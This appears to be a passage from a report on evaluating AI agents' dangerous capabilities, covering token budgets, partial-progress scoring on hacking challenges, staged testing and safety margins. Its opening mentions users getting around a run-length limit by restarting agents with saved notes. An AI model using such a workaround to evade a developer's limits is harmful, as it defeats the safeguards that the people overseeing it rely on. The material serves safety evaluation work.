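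A developer could limit customers' agents to the longest run it has tested. Users could get around this limit by having an agent save its notes and starting a new agent with them. The developer could also keep testing after release. The results would come late, but they would still be useful if many people were using the model by then, and the developer could add safeguards.

### Partial progress and safety margins

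Testers can get some warning from failed runs if they score how far the agent got. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) scores ten agents this way on ten hacking challenges, using an automatic grader that the researchers compared with human raters. The agents averaged between 8.8 million and 58.1 million tokens per run, and the researchers concluded that success depended more on the quality of the agents' decisions than on how much they did. An agent that completes more of an attack each time its budget grows is a good candidate for a longer test, even if it has never finished.

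Partial scores can overstate or understate how close an agent is to completing a task. An agent may complete nine of ten steps but lack the skill needed for the last, or it may find a route that skips the listed steps and score nothing until it succeeds.

Some testers start the agent partway through a task. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and an agent completes each one half the time when the previous stage is already done. Multiplying the ten chances gives about a 0.1% chance of completing the whole attack. The tester could estimate this from 20 short runs of each stage, whereas testing the whole attack directly would take about 1,000 full runs, on average, to see one success. But the estimate may be too low if the agent can take a route other than the tester's stages or go back to repair an earlier mistake.

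*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) examined two shortcuts for estimating an agent's success rate with a limited token budget. It concluded that neither was reliable enough for critical decisions on realistic tasks, and that only complete runs were reliable.

A developer that cannot forecast well can leave a safety margin, like Google's buffer below its critical levels, but must decide its size. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a rise of about 18 points for each tenfold increase. If the danger level is 40% and an attacker can use 100 times as many tokens as the tester, the margin at that rate has to be 36 points, so the developer should act when the model scores 4% in testing.

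With Brown's figures, the attacker's budget is 100,000 times the tester's. At the same slope, the margin would be about 90 points, and the developer would have to treat every model as dangerous, including those that score zero. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose by about one point per tenfold increase near the top of the usual budgets, so the margin would be five points. A single margin would therefore be far too large for some tests and far too small for others. A margin based on last year's model may also be too small for a newer model that makes better use of its tokens.

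The developer can replace part of this guess with a measurement by running a few of the most worrying tasks at a much larger budget. Running each of five tasks four times, at $10,000 per run, would cost $200,000. One success would show that the model already has the ability, but 20 failures would still be consistent with a 14% chance of success per run, which is high enough to attract an attacker with one valuable target.
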